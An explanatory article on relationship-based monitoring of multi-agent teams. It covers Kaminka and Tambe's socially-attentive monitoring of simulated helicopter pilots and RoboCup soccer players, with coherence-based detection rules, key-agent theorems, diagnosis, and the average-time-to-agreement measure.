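# Checking the relationships between agents to find failures in AI teams

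## What it means to check a relationship between agents

Relationship checking is a way to monitor a team of robots or software agents. A monitor tests conditions that should hold between two or more agents, such as that they follow the same plan or stay a certain distance apart, and raises an alarm when a condition fails. Relationship checking supplements the more common practice of testing each agent alone.

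A convoy shows the difference between checking each agent and checking the relationship between agents. Four cars set out for the same town, and each driver obeys the signs and follows the route as she understands it. At a junction, three cars turn left and the fourth drives straight on. An inspector riding in any one car, unable to see the others, would find that the driver was following her own directions. Someone on a bridge over the junction would see that the convoy had split, even without knowing where it was going.

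In *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, Kaminka and Tambe (2000) used a convoy to distinguish whether the cars share a heading from whether that heading leads to the destination. Only the shared heading is a relationship between the cars, and it can hold even when the whole convoy is on the wrong road. In an earlier paper, *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK*, they gave a reason for checking the relationship anyway. They hypothesised that it is often much easier to judge whether two agents are maintaining a relationship than whether either is acting correctly towards its goal. For example, two drivers' headings can be compared without the map and destination needed to judge their route.

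### Execution monitoring and the per-agent check

Relationship checks grew out of execution monitoring, a part of AI planning. *Execution Monitoring* (Fritz, 2005) defines it as verifying that a plan remains valid or optimal while an agent carries it out, and replanning when necessary. Monitoring is needed because planners work from a model of the world that is always incomplete. John McCarthy pointed out in 1977 that nobody can list every precondition for an action to work, so events eventually differ from what was predicted.

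One of the first such systems, PLANEX, ran on the mobile robot Shakey in the early 1970s. For each step of a plan, PLANEX kept the set of facts that had to be true for the plan to succeed from that step onwards. It checked these sets from last to first. If the last set held, the robot had reached its goal. Otherwise the robot carried out the step belonging to the latest set that held, and if none held, it needed a new plan. The robot could therefore skip steps whose effects had already come about by luck, and repeat steps that had not worked. As Fritz notes, it could also repeat a step forever if its model of the step's effects was wrong.

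PLANEX's tests all concerned one robot's plan. A condition monitor, which is a test that a designer attaches to an agent's task, also covers only one agent. An example is "when you see the sign for the town, turn left." Such a test is a per-agent check, meaning that it uses only one agent's state, actions or output. Per-agent checks can miss failures in a team. If the fourth driver misses the sign, the condition never becomes true, so the test never fires, and driving straight on is correct given what she has seen. Kaminka and Tambe's simulated helicopter pilots failed in this way, each behaving properly given its own inputs.

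Kaminka (1999), in *Execution Monitoring and Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Environments*, added that checking only for progress toward the goal ignores useful information. For example, a driver who missed a sign can recover by watching three other cars turn left, which is evidence that the sign was there. A monitor for a single robot looks for discrepancies between the world and the robot's internal picture of it. Erdem, Eiter and Faber (2004) surveyed logic-based systems that define the task this way in *Report on State of the Art in Logic-Based Execution Monitoring*. In a team, a monitor can also look for discrepancies between one member's picture and another's.

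### Relationships as relations on states

Kaminka and Tambe define a relationship as a relation on the state attributes of several agents, where the attributes can be beliefs, goals, plans or actions. In symbols, let S₁, …, Sₙ be the sets of states that agents 1 to n can be in. A team state is a list (s₁, …, sₙ) with one state for each agent, and a relationship is a set R of allowed team states. A relationship check asks whether the current team state belongs to R. The kinds that recur in monitoring work are these:

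- A joint plan is a plan that all members must carry out at the same time. All four drivers have to be on "turn left for the town".
- A formation is a required arrangement of distances, headings or speeds. Each helicopter in a group keeps its velocity within set bounds of the leader's.
- Mutual exclusion forbids certain agents to do the same thing, or hold the same resource, at the same time. Two cooks cannot both use the only pan.
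- A role dependency lets one role act only on what another role has produced or approved. The main body of a helicopter company moves up only after its scouts have reported.
- Role similarity is the expectation that agents with the same role behave alike. If one of two wingmen flies off on the mission and the other still hovers over the base, something is probably wrong.

Checking a joint plan and checking mutual exclusion both mean comparing the agents' plans. Equal plans satisfy a joint plan but violate mutual exclusion. Role similarity is the loosest of the five relationships. Kaminka and Tambe found that the measure of similarity had to be worked out separately for each task, and that a difference between two agents in the same role is not necessarily a failure.

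### What separate checks cannot enforce

For most relationships, per-agent checks cannot replace a relationship check, however many there are or how well they are chosen. A check on agent i accepts some set Cᵢ of that agent's states. The team passes when every agent's state is in its own accepted set, so the team states that pass form the product C₁ × … × Cₙ, the set of all combinations that take one accepted state from each agent. Separate checks can therefore exactly enforce a relationship R only if R is itself a product.

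Take two agents and one lock, and write 1 for an agent that holds the lock and 0 for one that does not. The allowed team states are (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). A product that contains (1,0) must accept state 1 for agent 1. If it also contains (0,1), it must accept state 1 for agent 2. It then contains (1,1), the one state the lock exists to prevent. The designer can let both agents hold the lock or forbid one of them ever to hold it:

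| Team state | Does the rule allow it? | Checks that let both agents hold the lock | Checks that let only agent 1 hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | yes | pass | pass |
| (1,0) | yes | pass | pass |
| (0,1) | yes | pass | false alarm |
| (1,1) | no | pass (a miss) | correct alarm |

A quick test works for other relationships. A set of allowed team states is a product exactly when you can replace one agent's state in any of them with that agent's state in any other, and the result is always allowed. A joint plan fails this test, because replacing the second agent's state in (left, left) with its state in (straight, straight) gives (left, straight), which is not allowed. With three agents and four plans, there are 64 team states, and all three agents agree in only 4 of them, but per-agent checks that let each agent follow any plan accept all 64. Formations also fail the test. A follower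 50 metres behind its leader is in the right place, but the leader's position now and the follower's position a minute ago do not make a formation.

Designers can get around this by settling the right answer from outside the team. If a timetable puts every agent on plan B from ten o'clock, the allowed set at that moment shrinks to a single team state, which is a product, and each agent needs only a clock to check itself. However, the team can no longer choose its plan in response to events. Another way is to write the relationship down where all agents can read it. If the lock records its holder's name, each agent's check becomes "I hold the lock only if my name is in the record", and two agents cannot both pass while holding it. But this check reads the record as well as the agent's own state, so the relationship still has to be checked, only now through the record. Giving each agent a private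 copy of the record would not work, because copies go out of date and requiring them to match is again a condition on two agents.

Researchers in program verification ran into the same limit with programs that have many threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of threads. Thread-modular verification avoids this by storing only the states of each thread. Malkis and Rybalchenko describe its complexity as polynomial and give mutual exclusion as their example of where it falls short. *Thread-Modular Verification and Cartesian Abstraction* (Malkis, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2006) treats the method as replacing the reachable joint states with a product that contains them. In the lock example, that product includes (1,1), so a verifier that relies on it cannot prove that a correct lock works, and a run-time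 monitor that accepts every state in it will miss a real collision. *Pointer Race Freedom* (2015) describes one remedy, tracking the states of pairs of threads instead of single threads. This is a form of relationship check, and it requires storing more states than tracking each thread separately.

### Detecting a failure and explaining it

A monitor is sound if it raises no false alarms and complete if it misses no real failures. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is sound and one that always does is complete. In the table, the checks that let both agents hold the lock are sound but incomplete, and the checks that let only agent 1 hold it are complete but unsound.

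"Real" here refers to the relationship. Suppose the third driver sees the fourth car go straight on. She cannot tell whether its driver wants petrol or has given up and gone home, but her report that the convoy has broken up is correct either way. Kaminka and Tambe count this as a true positive, even if the monitor is wrong about what the other agent is doing. By the same rule, if all four drivers are lost but still together, a report of no failure counts as a true negative.

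The monitor also needs a way to learn the agents' states. Agents can report them in messages, or an analyst can read them afterwards from a trace, the recorded sequence of a team's actions and messages. The monitor can also use plan recognition, which means inferring an agent's plan from its observable actions. Plan recognition still works when radio contact fails, but two plans can look the same from outside, and then the monitor has to guess which one the agent is following.

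Diagnosis, which means finding the agent or belief that caused the failure, is a separate step. Detecting a broken relationship doesn't identify the agent at fault, because (left, straight) shows only that the two drivers disagree, and the three cars may be the ones that misread the sign. Kaminka and Tambe's procedure works back from plans to beliefs. An agent that has just begun the left turn presumably believes it has seen the sign, an agent still on the main road presumably believes it has not, and the contradiction between these beliefs is the diagnosis. Agents differ harmlessly in many beliefs, so the search is practical only if the beliefs they must agree on are marked.

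### Where the demand for mutual belief comes from

Checking a relationship between agents requires a theory of teamwork, and the theories all rest on mutual belief: each agent believes a thing, believes that the others believe it, and so on without end. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, which signs and rules coordinate but which is not a team. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) had already shown how a convoy can fail when its drivers have only individual intentions. Driver A leads B home, each intends to do his part, and each knows this of the other. If A realises that he does not know where B lives, he rationally drops the goal as impossible, and nothing stops him from speeding away. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way. The remedy, which is the core of joint intentions theory, is a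 commitment that still binds an agent who privately learns that the goal is achieved or impossible. The agent may stop pursuing the goal, but must then take on the goal of making that fact mutually believed. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) develops the rival theory of SharedPlans, which does without a special joint attitude. It requires mutual belief in a recipe for the group's action, which may be incomplete, along with intentions that the whole action and the partners' parts of it succeed. Two cooks need not know the details of each other's dishes, but they must both know how they will make the dessert they are preparing together.

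In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Tambe turned these ideas into a working program called STEAM, which builds joint intentions into a hierarchy that resembles a SharedPlan. To begin a team plan, the leader broadcasts it and every member confirms. No member may end the plan without updating the team's mutual beliefs. Messages take time and can reveal a position, so an agent sends one only when τ × C > c, where τ is the probability that teammates do not already know the fact, C is the penalty for miscoordination and c measures the time and risk of sending the message. Pilots in clear weather therefore report an enemy tank but not their arrival at a waypoint.

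In STEAM, Tambe also defines role dependency formally as the implication "if i performs its role then j performs its role", which rules out only the case where i performs its role and j does not. The implication doesn't specify which agent acts first. A rule that i may act only after j has approved needs a state that records the approval.

Kaminka and Tambe cite a proof that attaining exact mutual belief is undecidable in theory, and practical systems approximate it. Their monitor tests whether the members' team plans match, which is a visible consequence of mutual belief.

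### Language-model agents and the harness

The same definitions apply to teams of language-model agents. A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, files and messages over many steps. It reads a task, requests a command, receives the output and continues from there. The model produces only text. The code around it, called the harness, assembles the text the model receives at each step, runs the tool calls the model requests, and decides which of them take effect.

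This makes the harness an obvious place for a relationship check, if it has access to more than one agent. It can hold back one agent's edit to a file while another agent has the file locked (mutual exclusion), or refuse to merge code until a reviewer's approval is on record (role dependency). It can also keep the trace, so a monitor has less to infer about what an agent did. Beliefs are harder to check. A STEAM agent has an explicit hierarchy of plans, each with stated conditions for starting and stopping, so a monitor can compare two agents' hierarchies level by level. A language-model agent's plan usually exists only as text, if the agent has written it down at all, and two agents can use the same words for different plans.

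## Helicopter pilots that followed different plans

Kaminka and Tambe built their relationship monitor because teams kept failing even though every member had explicit plans. They were developing automated helicopter pilots for ModSAF, a battlefield simulation developed commercially for the military. *The Role of Agent-Modeling in Agent Robustness* (Kaminka, Tambe and Hopper, 1998) describes exercises that could involve thousands of simulated pilots, tank commanders and infantry platoons. Sensors failed, radio messages went missing and mission orders arrived incomplete. The pilots flew in teams under STEAM, and two of their failures became test cases for the monitor.

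In the first failure, a scout and two attackers were flying to a way-point, a set position on their route. The attackers should have landed there to wait for a signal while the scout flew ahead to find the enemy. One attacker landed, but the other flew on towards the enemy with the scout because its sensor failed to register the way-point.

In the second failure, all three pilots recognized the way-point. The scout found the enemy and radioed the two attackers to join it, but one attacker did not receive the message and stayed behind indefinitely while the other two pilots continued the mission.

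No pilot noticed either failure. Each had condition monitors, but the first attacker's test for the way-point never fired, and neither did the second one's test for a message. A pilot that heard nothing to the contrary assumed that its teammates were still following the same plan. Because pilots could leave a landmark unannounced to save messages, one bad sensor was enough to leave them following different plans. Kaminka and colleagues point out that the failing attacker had seen its teammate land but did not use that information. People watching the simulation usually spotted such failures quickly, even when they could not tell which plan the landed helicopter had switched to.

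Kaminka and Tambe considered it impractical to solve this problem by having every pilot continuously report its plan, because the pilots were in hostile territory, the radio traffic would have been too heavy, and in some of the failures the radio had broken.

They collected dozens of similar reports from ModSAF and from simulated robot soccer. In a preliminary count, "upwards of 30%" of the reported failures involved a broken relationship, but they gave no totals and did not explain how they sorted the reports. People also notice this kind of failure easily, so it may be overrepresented in the reports. The figure is a good reason to look for relationship failures, but weak evidence of how common they are in other systems.

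### Inferring each pilot's plan

Each pilot's plans form a tree. At the top is the plan to execute the mission, and below it are alternative ways of doing so, down to details such as low-level flight. At any moment a pilot follows a single path from the top of the tree to the bottom. Every plan has selection conditions, which must hold before the pilot starts it, and termination conditions, which make the pilot stop. Some are team plans, which all members should be executing together, and the rest are individual plans. Four team plans on the second level matter here:

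| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| F: fly the flight plan | fly | flies |
| W: wait at the way-point | land | flies ahead |
| J: join the scout | fly | lands |
| H: halt on orders from headquarters | land | lands |

The monitor runs inside one of the pilots and uses what that pilot can observe about its teammates, such as their speed and altitude. A plan-recognition program called RESL takes the complete tree for each teammate and marks every path that fits the teammate's behaviour. Often more than one path fits. Suppose all three pilots have reached the way-point and correctly switched to W. The scout is flying, so it could be on F or W. Each attacker is on the ground, so it could be on W or H. An outside observer has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hypotheses about what the team is doing. An attacker that monitors its own team knows its own plan, which leaves four. Each additional agent with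 two candidate plans doubles the number of team hypotheses, so RESL stores the candidates for each agent rather than every combination.

To test a hypothesis, the monitor compares the pilots' plans level by level, starting at the top. All three are executing the mission, so the first level matches. If one pilot is executing F and another W at the second level, they disagree about a team plan, and the monitor reports a failure. If the second level also matches, the comparison stops at the individual plans below it, because these can differ when pilots have different parts in the same team plan. In W, for example, an attacker waits on the ground while a scout flies ahead.

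### The most and the least coherent hypothesis

When hypotheses conflict, the monitor needs a rule for choosing one. Kaminka and Tambe rank them by coherence, which they define as the number of agents divided by the number of different plans in the hypothesis:

- (W,W,W) has three agents and one plan, so its coherence is 3.
- (W,W,H) has three agents and two plans, so its coherence is 3/2.
- (F,W,H) has three agents and three plans, so its coherence is 1.

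Their first rule is to pick the most coherent hypothesis and break ties at random. The reasoning is that the pilots are trying to work together, so they should agree more often than they disagree. The rule resembles the common practice in fault diagnosis of preferring the explanation with the fewest faults. For detection, it amounts to raising an alarm only if no single plan is a candidate for every agent.

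The opposite rule picks the least coherent hypothesis. It raises an alarm unless every agent has only one candidate plan and all agents have the same one.

Kaminka and Tambe tried both rules on every variation of the missed way-point. Each of the three pilots either registers the way-point and switches to W or misses it and stays on F, which gives eight cases. The table lists the plans in the order attacker 1, attacker 2, scout. The last three columns show the hypothesis the monitoring pilot chose and the result. Case 2 is the original failure.

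| Case | Actual plans | Attacker 1 monitors, most coherent | Attacker 1 monitors, least coherent | Scout monitors, most coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W,W,W | W,W,W: no alarm | W,H,F: false alarm | W,W,W: no alarm |
| 2 | F,W,W | F,W,F: alarm | F,H,W: alarm | F,W,W: alarm |
| 3 | W,F,W | W,F,W: alarm | W,F,F: alarm | W,F,W: alarm |
| 4 | F,F,W | F,F,F: miss | F,F,W: alarm | F,F,W: alarm |
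| 5 | W,W,F | W,W,W: miss | W,H,F: alarm | H,H,F: alarm |
| 6 | F,W,F | F,W,F: alarm | F,H,W: alarm | F,H,F: alarm |
| 7 | W,F,F | W,F,F: alarm | W,F,F: alarm | H,F,F: alarm |
| 8 | F,F,F | F,F,F: no alarm | F,F,W: false alarm | F,F,F: no alarm |

J is not among the hypotheses, although a flying attacker could in principle be on its way to join the scout. Including J would not change any of the results.

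When attacker 1 chooses the most coherent hypothesis, it gives no false alarms but misses the failures in cases 4 and 5. In case 4, both attackers have missed the way-point and only the scout has switched to W. Attacker 1 knows that it is following F and sees the other two helicopters flying. The scout flies under both F and W, so (F,F,F) fits what attacker 1 can see, and attacker 1 chooses it as the most coherent. In case 5, the attackers have landed and the scout has missed the way-point. Attacker 1 chooses (W,W,W) because the scout would also be flying under W.

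Kaminka and Tambe proved (Theorem 1) that preferring the most coherent hypothesis gives sound detection, meaning no false alarms, provided that plan recognition never drops an agent's true plan from its candidates. Suppose all the agents are on the same plan P. Then P is a candidate for every agent, so the hypothesis that they are all on P is available and has the highest possible coherence. The monitor can choose a different hypothesis only if it is equally coherent, which means it also assigns all the agents the same plan, so the monitor raises no alarm in either case.

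With the least coherent hypothesis, attacker 1 catches all six failures, including cases 4 and 5, but it also raises an alarm in case 1, where everything has gone right, and in case 8, where all three pilots are still on F. By Theorem 2, this rule always gives complete detection under the same condition. If two agents are on different plans, the true hypothesis contains at least two plans. The least coherent hypothesis contains at least as many, so it also shows a disagreement.

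The monitor can also apply both rules. If the most coherent hypothesis shows a failure, a failure has occurred, and if the least coherent hypothesis shows none, no failure has occurred. If the two results differ, the monitor reports a possible failure and has to verify it, for example by radio. Using only the least coherent hypothesis, attacker 1 would raise an alarm in all eight cases and have to verify each one. Using both rules, it has to verify only cases 1, 4, 5 and 8.

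This saves less than half the work, because the eight cases are not equally common. Case 1, the normal outcome at a way-point, is one of the four that still need verifying. An attacker using this method would therefore have to call the scout whenever the mission was going well, which is close to the constant reporting the monitor was supposed to avoid.

### Why one monitor cannot have both properties

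Cases 1 and 5 show why a different way of ranking hypotheses by coherence would not solve the problem. In both cases, attacker 1 is on W, attacker 2 is on the ground, and the scout is flying, so attacker 1 has the same four hypotheses: (W,W,W), (W,W,F), (W,H,W) and (W,H,F). It must choose (W,W,W) to avoid a false alarm in case 1, but one of the others to avoid a miss in case 5. A deterministic rule that ranks hypotheses by coherence alone always makes the same choice from the same list, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

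Theorem 3 generalises this to any team with an agent that behaves identically under two team plans. For such a team, no deterministic rule based on coherence alone gives both sound and complete detection. The proof does not depend on how coherence is defined, and Kaminka and Tambe's 1999 paper stated the result for any rule that uses no outside knowledge. Choosing at random would not help, because the choice would sometimes be wrong. Attacker 1 needs information beyond its teammates' current behaviour.

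### Key agents

The scout already has the missing information because it knows its own plan. In case 5, it is on F and sees both attackers on the ground. They could be on W or H but not F, so the scout knows that the team has split. In case 4, it is on W and sees both attackers flying, so they can't be on W. The scout catches all six failures with no false alarms using only the most coherent hypothesis, as the last column of the table shows.

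The scout succeeds where attacker 1 fails because of whom each one watches. Attackers fly under plan F and land under plan W, so an agent following one of these plans can tell when an attacker is following the other. The scout flies under both plans, so watching it doesn't reveal which one it is following.

Kaminka and Tambe call an agent whose behaviour separates two plans a key agent for those plans. To define this exactly, let M(A, B/P) be the set of plans that a monitoring agent A considers possible for agent B while B is executing plan P. Then B is a key agent for P₁ and P₂ if, for every monitoring agent A,

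M(A, B/P₁) ∩ M(A, B/P₂) = ∅.

According to the table of behaviours, an attacker executing F could be on F or J, and one executing W could be on W or H. These sets share no plan, so the attackers are key agents for F and W. The scout could be on F or W whichever of the two it is executing, so it is not a key agent for that pair.

If an agent on P₁ watches a key agent on P₂, it always detects the disagreement, because P₁ is not among the plans that fit what it sees. Detection need not be mutual. In case 5, only the scout detects its disagreement with the attackers. If the scout were on F and the attackers on J, the roles would reverse. The scout would see the attackers flying and suspect nothing, while they would see that the scout had not landed. The scout's perfect record in the eight cases is therefore specific to the way-point, and the general guarantee needs more than one observer.

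Theorem 4 guarantees that no member of the team raises a false alarm (soundness) and that at least one member notices each disagreement (completeness). It requires every pair of team plans to have at least one key agent, and every member to watch all the key agents and use the most coherent hypothesis.

Soundness follows from Theorem 1. For completeness, suppose that one agent is on Pᵢ and another is on Pⱼ, and let k be a key agent for these two plans. If k is on one of these plans, every agent on the other notices. If k is on a third plan, its behaviour cannot match both Pᵢ and Pⱼ, because then k would not be a key agent for them, so the agents on at least one of these plans notice.

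The last step works only if resemblance goes in both directions, an assumption the 2000 paper did not state. If an agent on Q can look as if it is on Pᵢ, an agent on Pᵢ must also be able to look as if it is on Q. Without this assumption, k's behaviour under Q might fit both plans even though its behaviour under each of those plans is unmistakable. *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents* (Kaminka and Bowling, 2002) added a symmetry assumption to the definition of a key agent.

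The helicopter team easily meets the condition on plans. Its four plans are the possible combinations of the attackers flying or landing and the scout flying or landing, so any two plans differ for the attackers, the scout or both. Kaminka and Tambe argue that many teams have this property, because members usually have different roles and roles usually look different from outside.

The method is also simpler than centralised monitoring. Each agent keeps one hypothesis, which may be wrong, and does not have to verify anything by radio. But the theorem guarantees only that some member will notice a failure, and that may not be the member that has to change its plan. In the second ModSAF failure, the scout could see that one attacker was still on the ground, but the same broken radio link that caused the failure might have kept the scout from alerting that attacker.

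### When the assumptions fail

Both guarantees depend on complete plan recognition, meaning that an agent's true plan is always among its candidates. Suppose the whole team is on W, but the scout is flying at an altitude that the plan library lists only under F. W is then missing from the scout's candidates, so the three pilots have no candidate plan in common, and even the most coherent hypothesis produces a false alarm. The reverse error hides a real failure, because a pilot that has strayed onto F appears to be on W if the library lists its behaviour only under W.

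Kaminka and Tambe report that recognition was generally complete in their domains. Their conditions were favourable because the monitor recognised plans using the same kind of plan tree that controlled the pilots. A monitor for agents written by someone else would not have that advantage.

The theorems also assume what Kaminka and Tambe call a simple team, in which all members share every team plan. Many teams divide into sub-teams with different plans, such as the defenders and forwards of a soccer team. Comparing a defender's plan with a forward's would produce a false alarm even when both are playing correctly, so the monitor has to know who belongs to which sub-team. When agents must follow different plans, as in mutual exclusion, the two coherence rules swap guarantees, but Kaminka and Tambe could not extend the key-agent result to this case.

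If a pair of plans has no key agent, two agents can follow different plans while each believes the other is following the same one. Designers can look for such pairs in advance. Kaminka and Tambe suggest marking the points in a mission where the team might split and having the agents exchange messages there. Agents could also check for these points during the mission by working out how their own actions look to their teammates.

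Messages help because any agent can become a key agent by reporting its state, as Kaminka and Bowling point out. A team therefore needs only enough reports to tell apart the plans that look alike, not constant radio contact.

The hardest condition to meet in a large team is that every member watches all the key agents. All three helicopter pilots are key agents for some pair of plans, so each has to see the other two, which is feasible with three aircraft. A player in simulated soccer has ten teammates but typically sees two or three at a time. Kaminka and Bowling proved that a weaker condition is enough. For any given pair of plans, the key agents must still all watch each other, but every other agent has to watch only one of them.

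They then reconstructed who could see whom in thousands of soccer situations. Without communication, even the weaker condition held in only about 5% of them, so sound and complete detection by sight alone could rarely be guaranteed. They suspected that it would be enough for each key agent to watch, or be watched by, one other key agent. That was true in more than 70% of the situations, but they had not proved that it was enough.

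Kaminka and Bowling had more success reducing computing time. Their program YOYO keeps a single plan tree for the whole team and stores only hypotheses in which all members agree. When no such hypothesis fits the observations, it reports a disagreement. With 3,000 simulated agents, YOYO took less than half a second per check, while RESL took 400 to 650 seconds on average in most of the test domains. But YOYO cannot identify which agents disagree or how badly the team has split. A later paper, *Detecting disagreements in large-scale multi-agent teams*, still lists lost contact between agents and exponential growth in the number of possible coordination failures as obstacles to monitoring large teams.

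### From an alarm to an explanation

As in the convoy example, the monitor infers the beliefs behind a disagreement from the conditions attached to each plan. An agent still executing a plan presumably believes that none of the plan's termination conditions hold, and an agent that has just started a plan presumably believes that the plan's selection conditions hold.

In the original way-point failure, attacker 1 is still on F. That plan ends when a pilot sees the enemy, detects the way-point or receives an order to halt, so attacker 1's relevant beliefs are

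B₁ = {¬WayPoint, ¬Enemy, ¬HaltOrder},

where ¬ means "not". Attacker 1 sees its teammate land and takes it to be on W. A pilot starts W when it detects the way-point and ends it when a message arrives from the scout, which gives

B₂ = {WayPoint, ¬ScoutMessageReceived}.

The two sets contradict each other on one point only, the way-point, and this contradiction is the diagnosis.

Working out an agent's beliefs can take a large search. If the old plan has T possible reasons for ending and the new one has P possible reasons for starting, there are 2ᵀ × 2ᴾ combinations of reasons. For the switch from F to W, this is 2³ × 2¹ = 16. Kaminka and Tambe discard combinations that contradict themselves and prefer the smallest of the rest. The monitor also has to recognise the new plan as soon as it begins, because a selection condition may stop being true soon afterwards.

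Attacker 1 can now repair the failure by adopting its teammate's belief. It then believes that it has reached the way-point, so it stops executing F, switches to W and lands. In *What is Wrong With Us?*, Kaminka and Tambe (1998) report that recovery worked in every run in which the monitor produced a diagnosis.

In a subtler failure from the same paper, enemy fire had brought down the scout, but only some of its teammates knew. Those who knew began exchanging messages to replace it, and the others ignored the messages because they did not understand the reason for them. A pilot with the monitor could infer from the messages that its teammates had started to replan. They would replan only if waiting at the way-point had become pointless, which could only mean that the scout could not complete its mission.

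Adopting a teammate's belief is safe only if sensors never report things that are not there, though they may miss things. Kaminka and Tambe made this assumption for recovery. If a faulty sensor had made the teammate land in the wrong place, attacker 1 would have copied the mistake. In their 1999 paper, they also warn that two agents may keep swapping plans, each adopting the other's.

Simply imitating a teammate would be worse. An attacker that always copied the other attacker would land correctly in cases 2 and 6 but would follow a failing teammate away from the way-point in cases 3 and 7. The scout would have nobody to copy because no teammate shares its role.

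Diagnosis needs a more accurate hypothesis than detection does. In one variation of the lost radio message, the scout found the enemy, called the attackers and switched to J, but neither attacker received the call, so both stayed on W. The scout saw two helicopters that were not moving. They could both have been on W or both on H, and these hypotheses were equally coherent, so the scout picked H at random. The alarm was correct, since neither W nor H is J, but the diagnosis was wrong. H would mean that headquarters had ordered a halt, when the real cause was a lost message.

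A wrong hypothesis can also be wrong about which agents agree. In the original way-point failure, attacker 1 is the only pilot on F. Three hypotheses that fit its observations tie as the most coherent: (F,W,F), (F,H,F) and the true one, (F,W,W). Attacker 1 picked (F,W,F), in which the scout is also on F. It correctly detected a disagreement but wrongly counted itself in the majority, so a majority vote based on that hypothesis would have blamed the attacker that landed in the right place.

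### When all three pilots fail together

In case 8, all three pilots miss the way-point and fly on. The mission has gone wrong, but the pilots agree on F, so no relationship is broken and the monitor correctly reports no failure. The same thing can happen after the way-point. If the scout never identifies the enemy, it keeps searching indefinitely while the attackers wait on the ground, and all three still agree on W. Teams of language-model agents can also agree on a mistake.

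This affects how to count the monitor's successes. The 1998 experiments covered the same eight cases twice, with the monitor running first in an attacker and then in the scout. At least one pilot failed in 14 of the 16 runs. The monitor detected 11 of these failures and diagnosed 9. In two of the three runs it missed, all three pilots had failed together, so it detected 11 of the 12 failures that broke a relationship between pilots. The 1998 paper counts a shared failure as a miss, and the 2000 paper counts it as a true negative.

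The remaining miss was case 4, when an attacker was monitoring. That early version used a different plan-recognition method, which commits to one interpretation of each agent's behaviour. With an attacker monitoring, it caught case 5, which the later version missed. The choice of plan-recognition method can therefore change which failures a monitor catches, even with the same team and mission.

Kaminka and Tambe argue that per-agent checks would have detected none of the 14 failures, even if all three pilots had run them, because a pilot whose sensor misses the way-point has nothing to check the sensor against. They did not run a separate system to confirm this, but the pilots' existing condition monitors for the way-point did not catch the original failure.

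A reviewer asked what would happen if the pilots had the relationship monitor but not the condition monitors. Kaminka and Tambe answered that no pilot would detect the way-point, all three would fly on together, and the relationship monitor would find nothing wrong. The relationship monitor had caught one pilot's mistake only because another pilot's condition monitor had worked.

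## Soccer teams judged from traces and a large team judged from its messages

The three helicopter pilots always had to follow the same team plan, so any difference between their team plans was a failure. But a soccer team divides its work, and an attacker who follows the same plan as a defender is probably in the wrong place. Kaminka and Tambe faced this problem with the teams they built for RoboCup, a competition in which teams of 11 software players play simulated matches.

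Their players formed four sub-teams: attackers, midfielders, defenders, and a "goalies" group of the goalkeeper and two close defenders. All 11 shared the plan of playing the game, and under it each sub-team had its own plan. When communication failed, a player sometimes switched from its sub-team's plan to another sub-team's.

### When the same plan is the failure

Kaminka and Tambe treat this as mutual exclusion: players from different sub-teams must not be on the same plan. The monitor still compares plan trees, but now reports a failure when they match. The helicopter pilots had a similar rule. They attacked by hiding behind a hill, rising, firing and hiding again. In some versions of the plan, no two pilots were allowed to fire at the same time, but with limited radio contact, two sometimes rose together.

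Reversing the comparison also reverses what the two coherence rules guarantee. Suppose a midfielder is watching an attacker and a defender. The defender is clearly on Defend. The attacker has dropped back into its own half, which fits Defend but could also be part of Attack. That leaves two hypotheses:

- (Attack, Defend) has two agents and two plans, so its coherence is 1.
- (Defend, Defend) has two agents and one plan, so its coherence is 2.

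A monitor that picks the most coherent hypothesis raises an alarm, which is false if the attacker is only waiting for the ball. Picking the least coherent hypothesis avoids that false alarm but misses the failure if the attacker has joined the defence.

Detection is sound with the least coherent hypothesis (Theorem 5) and complete with the most coherent one (Theorem 6). The proofs reverse those for joint plans and again require that an agent's true plan is always among its candidates.

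The proofs assume that every agent in the group must be on a different plan, and neither example fully fits this assumption. Two defenders should be on the same plan, and two helicopters may hide at the same time. A soccer monitor can avoid the problem by comparing two players at a time, each from a different sub-team. A helicopter monitor has to ignore cases where two helicopters are on the same plan, unless it is the firing plan.

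The guarantee for teams whose members all watch each other does not carry over. It depends on key agents, whose behaviour can prove that two plans differ. It takes more to prove that two plans are the same. If agents A and B are both on P, A can be certain of the match only if B's behaviour fits no other plan, or

M(A, B/P) = {P}.

This holds if B is a key agent for every pair of plans that includes P, whereas the original theorem needed only one key agent for each pair. No pilot in the helicopter team meets this condition, because any action a pilot takes fits two of the four team plans. Kaminka and Tambe left the problem to future work.

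### A helicopter left hovering at base

Agents that agree on a team plan can still fail in their individual parts of it. In one ModSAF run, three helicopters were due to leave their base on a mission. One pilot failed to process its orders correctly and kept hovering over the base while the other two flew off. All three had selected the same team plan, so comparing team plans did not reveal the failure. The pilots differed further down the tree, in the individual plans that set each pilot's altitude and speed.

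Pilots are free to choose different individual plans, so the monitor needs a measure of how similar two agents in the same role should be. The hovering pilot compared its plan with the plan of the other subordinate in the formation and found them different enough to report a possible failure.

How much difference between agents signals a failure depends on the task. It is a bad sign if one helicopter hovers while another flies ahead on the way out of base, but in an attack from behind a hill, the plan requires one to hide while another fires. A measure tuned to the first task would raise false alarms in the second.

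A difference between individual plans may be harmless, so the monitor passes the alarm to the diagnosis step for verification. When only two agents share a role, the comparison cannot show which is at fault. This is less of a problem in a swarm, where one robot can differ from dozens of others.

### How long a team takes to agree

Players in a soccer match rarely have time to diagnose a failure and recover from it. Kaminka and Tambe therefore wrote a program called Teamore that reviews games afterwards and gives the designer a measure of teamwork. Teamore reads each player's actual plans from the trace, so it doesn't need plan recognition or have to rank competing hypotheses.

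Its main measure is average time to agreement (ATA). A switch begins when the first member of a team selects a new team plan. It ends when all members agree again, either because the others have followed or because the first has gone back to the old plan. If a game has K switches, and switch k lasts from time sₖ to time eₖ, then

ATA = (1/K) × Σ (eₖ − sₖ).

A game lasts 6,000 simulator ticks. A team whose members always change plans together has an ATA of 0, and one that disagrees from start to finish has an ATA of 6,000. ATA doesn't account for how often a team disagrees. A team with 100 switches that take 10 ticks each has a better ATA than a team with a single switch that takes 20 ticks, although the first team spends 50 times as long in disagreement.

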